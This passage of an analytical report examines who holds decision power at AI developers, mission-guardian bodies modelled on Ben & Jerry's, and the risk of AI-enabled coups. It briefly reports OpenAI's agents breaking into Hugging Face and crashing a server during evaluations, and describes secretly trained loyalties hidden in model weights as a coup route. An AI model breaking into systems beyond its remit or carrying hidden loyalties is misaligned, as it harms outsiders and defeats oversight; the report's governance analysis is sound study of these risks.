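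OpenAI's position changes most when past events are taken into account. In November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out, because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A lasting dismissal therefore required both a board majority and enough employees willing to stay to keep the company running. Altman also has a large role in ordinary decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that, under OpenAI's testing policy, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. One person can therefore approve a release, although the safety committee can still halt it.

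Alliances could concentrate power further. If Altman could always count on three of the foundation's other directors, the four would have 36% of the votes but would be decisive in 112 of the 128 ways the other seven could vote. Their combined index would be 57%, and each of the others would have about 6%. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes the current board as one that Altman selected. If that is right, such an alliance is likely, but the public evidence doesn't show how much influence Altman had over the appointments since 2023.

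Alphabet and OpenAI would probably change places if the ranking measured how securely the chief executive holds the job. Sundar Pichai could reorganise Google DeepMind's leadership in August 2026 without a shareholder vote, so one person was enough to change who runs the laboratory. But Pichai has no large block of votes to protect his own job, and Page and Brin can replace the board without his consent. Nobody has publicly tried to dismiss him, so his position is untested, whereas Altman has survived a dismissal.

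Command at Anthropic looks more concentrated in practice than on paper. Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and announced the training delay of November 2026, and neither the board nor the trust is known to have voted on either decision. This adjustment to the formal picture is less certain than the one for OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders and the trust have never publicly disagreed.

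Command is still most concentrated in Musk and Zuckerberg, with exceptions. If xAI's account is right, a single employee rewrote Grok's instructions in February 2025, so the smallest deciding group was still one person, but not Musk. At Meta, a shareholder lawsuit has held up Zuckerberg's plan for non-voting shares. Liang can probably decide alone whether to publish DeepSeek's models, but not which foreign chips to import.

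### Whether a mission body is a second centre of power

On paper, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust increase the number of people who must agree. They are a second centre of power only if they can prevail when management or investors want something else. Fried and Reiter (2026) examine this question in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, using the history of the ice cream company.

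One paper studies "self-appointed mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. It identifies only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia and Bosch have mission bodies but no such investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have both, but their missions fit well with making a profit.

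Critics usually say that guardians do too little because the company needs investors' money and the cooperation of its founders and employees. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, made a similar point about OpenAI's shared directors, telling Stokel-Walker that it is hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them for a bad decision or reward them with a bonus for advancing an open-ended mission. Guardians may therefore cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors and also defeating their own purpose.

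#### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board with eleven seats, two of which it filled itself. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board oversaw the social mission and could block some uses of the trademark, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

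For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected, and Unilever kept the factory open, according to a complaint the board later filed in court. If that account is right, the board prevailed over the company's sole owner without owning any of the company itself.

In July 2021 the board decided, over Unilever's objections, to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. It wanted to end sales in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Israeli law did not let the licensee sell in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories, so ending those sales meant leaving Israel altogether. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued.

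Unilever settled that lawsuit in June 2022 by giving the licensee, whose contract would have expired at the end of the year, permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the territories. The board had caused the opposite of what it wanted. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

The harm to the mission is clearer than the harm to investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value over a short period in 2021, but it published disappointing results at about the same time. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor, so the boycott was at most one of several causes. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

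#### Too much power or too little

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, draws on the example of Ben & Jerry's and treats an unchecked parent company as the danger to a subsidiary with a social purpose. It proposes duties to protect the subsidiary.

Both readings fit the facts. The board could announce that sales would end, but Unilever had the money, the staff and the practical ability to transfer the business. Letting investors dismiss the board might have prevented the announcement, while giving the board a clearer right to approve any transfer might have prevented Unilever from reversing the decision. The better remedy depends on whether the board was right to act. Fried and Reiter think it was not, because the company's original social mission had nothing to do with the conflict.

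The board kept some power even after it lost. In a December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. The two sides then fought over which groups should receive the money, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably rejected the board's first choices. For more than twenty years, the board was a second centre of power on some questions, though Unilever usually had more ways to retaliate.

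#### The same argument applied to OpenAI

Fried and Reiter treat Altman's dismissal as the second example of double trouble. The directors risked the investors' money, Altman returned, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start competitors.

This example is weaker because the law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to product safety. Some of the researchers might have left anyway. In June 2026 Fried told Gioino that all the directors who cared about safety were gone, but three months later the foundation appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano. The mission body also survived, and its safety committee has twice formally requested that a model be delayed. The committee is therefore a more plausible second centre of power than the foundation's full board, most of whose members also run the company.

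The future of OpenAI's structure may depend on regulators as well as directors. If the structure makes a stock market listing difficult, Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreements. There is no public sign that it has done so.

#### The override right that changed hands

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". Fried expects trustees to back down when investors strongly object, which would let the trustees influence the company without ruining it. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the same power makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little.

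The paper was finished on May 3, 2026, before Anthropic created the founders' Class F share. It defines accountability to investors as investors' power to replace the people in charge. By that definition, none of Anthropic's seven directors is now accountable to outside investors as long as a majority of the founders agree. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees now hold the override right instead.

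Outside investors therefore have less protection than Fried and Reiter described, unless they kept a separate right that Anthropic has not made public. The trustees have less to fear from shareholders who want quick profits and more to fear from the people who run the company. The founders' large stockholdings still give them a financial reason to avoid ruinous decisions, though they have pledged to give most of that stock away.

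Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies will do society much good, since other companies will pursue any profitable opportunity that a company with guardians gives up. This objection is serious where several developers can build the same model at about the same time, but weaker against a body that prevents a company from carelessly harming outsiders. For instance, a committee that had stopped OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face would have prevented that attack whatever other developers did.

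### Whether concentration is dangerous

The most serious argument against concentrated command is that a few people could use advanced AI to seize political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who takes over a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may no longer need them.

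"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. Somebody could secretly train loyalty into systems that other people use, including the military. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons development. The danger may come from a head of state or military commander as well as from the leaders of an AI company.

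In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the directors to back down by threatening to leave, because the company could not operate without its staff. The same threat would restrain a chief executive who ordered employees to do something illegal. If AI systems did most of the research, the company could keep working with fewer people, and the remaining employees would lose much of their leverage. Command would become more concentrated without any change to the company's charter or shares.

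The second danger depends more on how many people must approve a change to a model's training, and how many others can inspect it, than on who holds the votes for directors. Users noticed the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in February 2025, and xAI removed it. A loyalty hidden in a model's weights might be much harder to find. Even a company with a large and independent board would be vulnerable if two engineers could add one without review.

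The argument depends on abilities that AI systems may not have soon, and on courts, armies and competing developers failing to respond. But the harm could be permanent, so it would be unwise to wait for a first example before requiring several people to approve sensitive changes. The argument also counts against giving one government exclusive control of the best models.

The main argument for concentrating command is speed. A chief executive can cancel a release in an afternoon, while a board has to meet, read the evidence and agree. Fried told Gioino that needing the approval of Anthropic's trust, or of the directors it appoints, can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Amodei's announcement of a training delay suggests that a strong chief executive can use this speed for safety, though others at Anthropic may have helped make the decision. Concentration also prevents the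 person in charge from blaming a committee.

But someone who can halt a release quickly can also approve one quickly. Musk could have switched off Grok's editing of images of real people at once, yet X blocked such edits only under outside pressure. It is also odd to call a person accountable when nobody can dismiss them. Of the American chief executives, Pichai may come closest to being a single accountable decision-maker, since he can halt a Gemini release and two people can have him replaced, but those two are not accountable to the other shareholders.

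A developer can stop an activity quickly even if it takes several people to start it. Suppose Tern is about to release a model, and Holm and two directors each review it. Each reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

| Rule at Tern | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Holm decides alone | 60% | 10% |
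| Two of the three must vote to stop | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three can stop it | 93.6% | 27.1% |

Majority voting barely improves the chance of catching a dangerous model, but it prevents most false alarms. Letting any reviewer stop the release catches far more dangerous models but also delays more models that are safe. Those delays may be worth accepting if each one costs a few weeks of revenue and releasing a dangerous model could kill people.

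These figures hold only if the three reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same summary from Holm's staff, they may miss the same danger, and the 93.6% could fall as low as 60%. Adding reviewers therefore helps most when they have their own access to the tests.

A company could apply the same principle to restarts by letting any responsible employee pause a risky experiment but requiring a second person from outside the team to approve resuming it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days after its agents had crashed a server. A second reviewer might have made the same mistake, but would have had to decide whether the agents were safe to run again.
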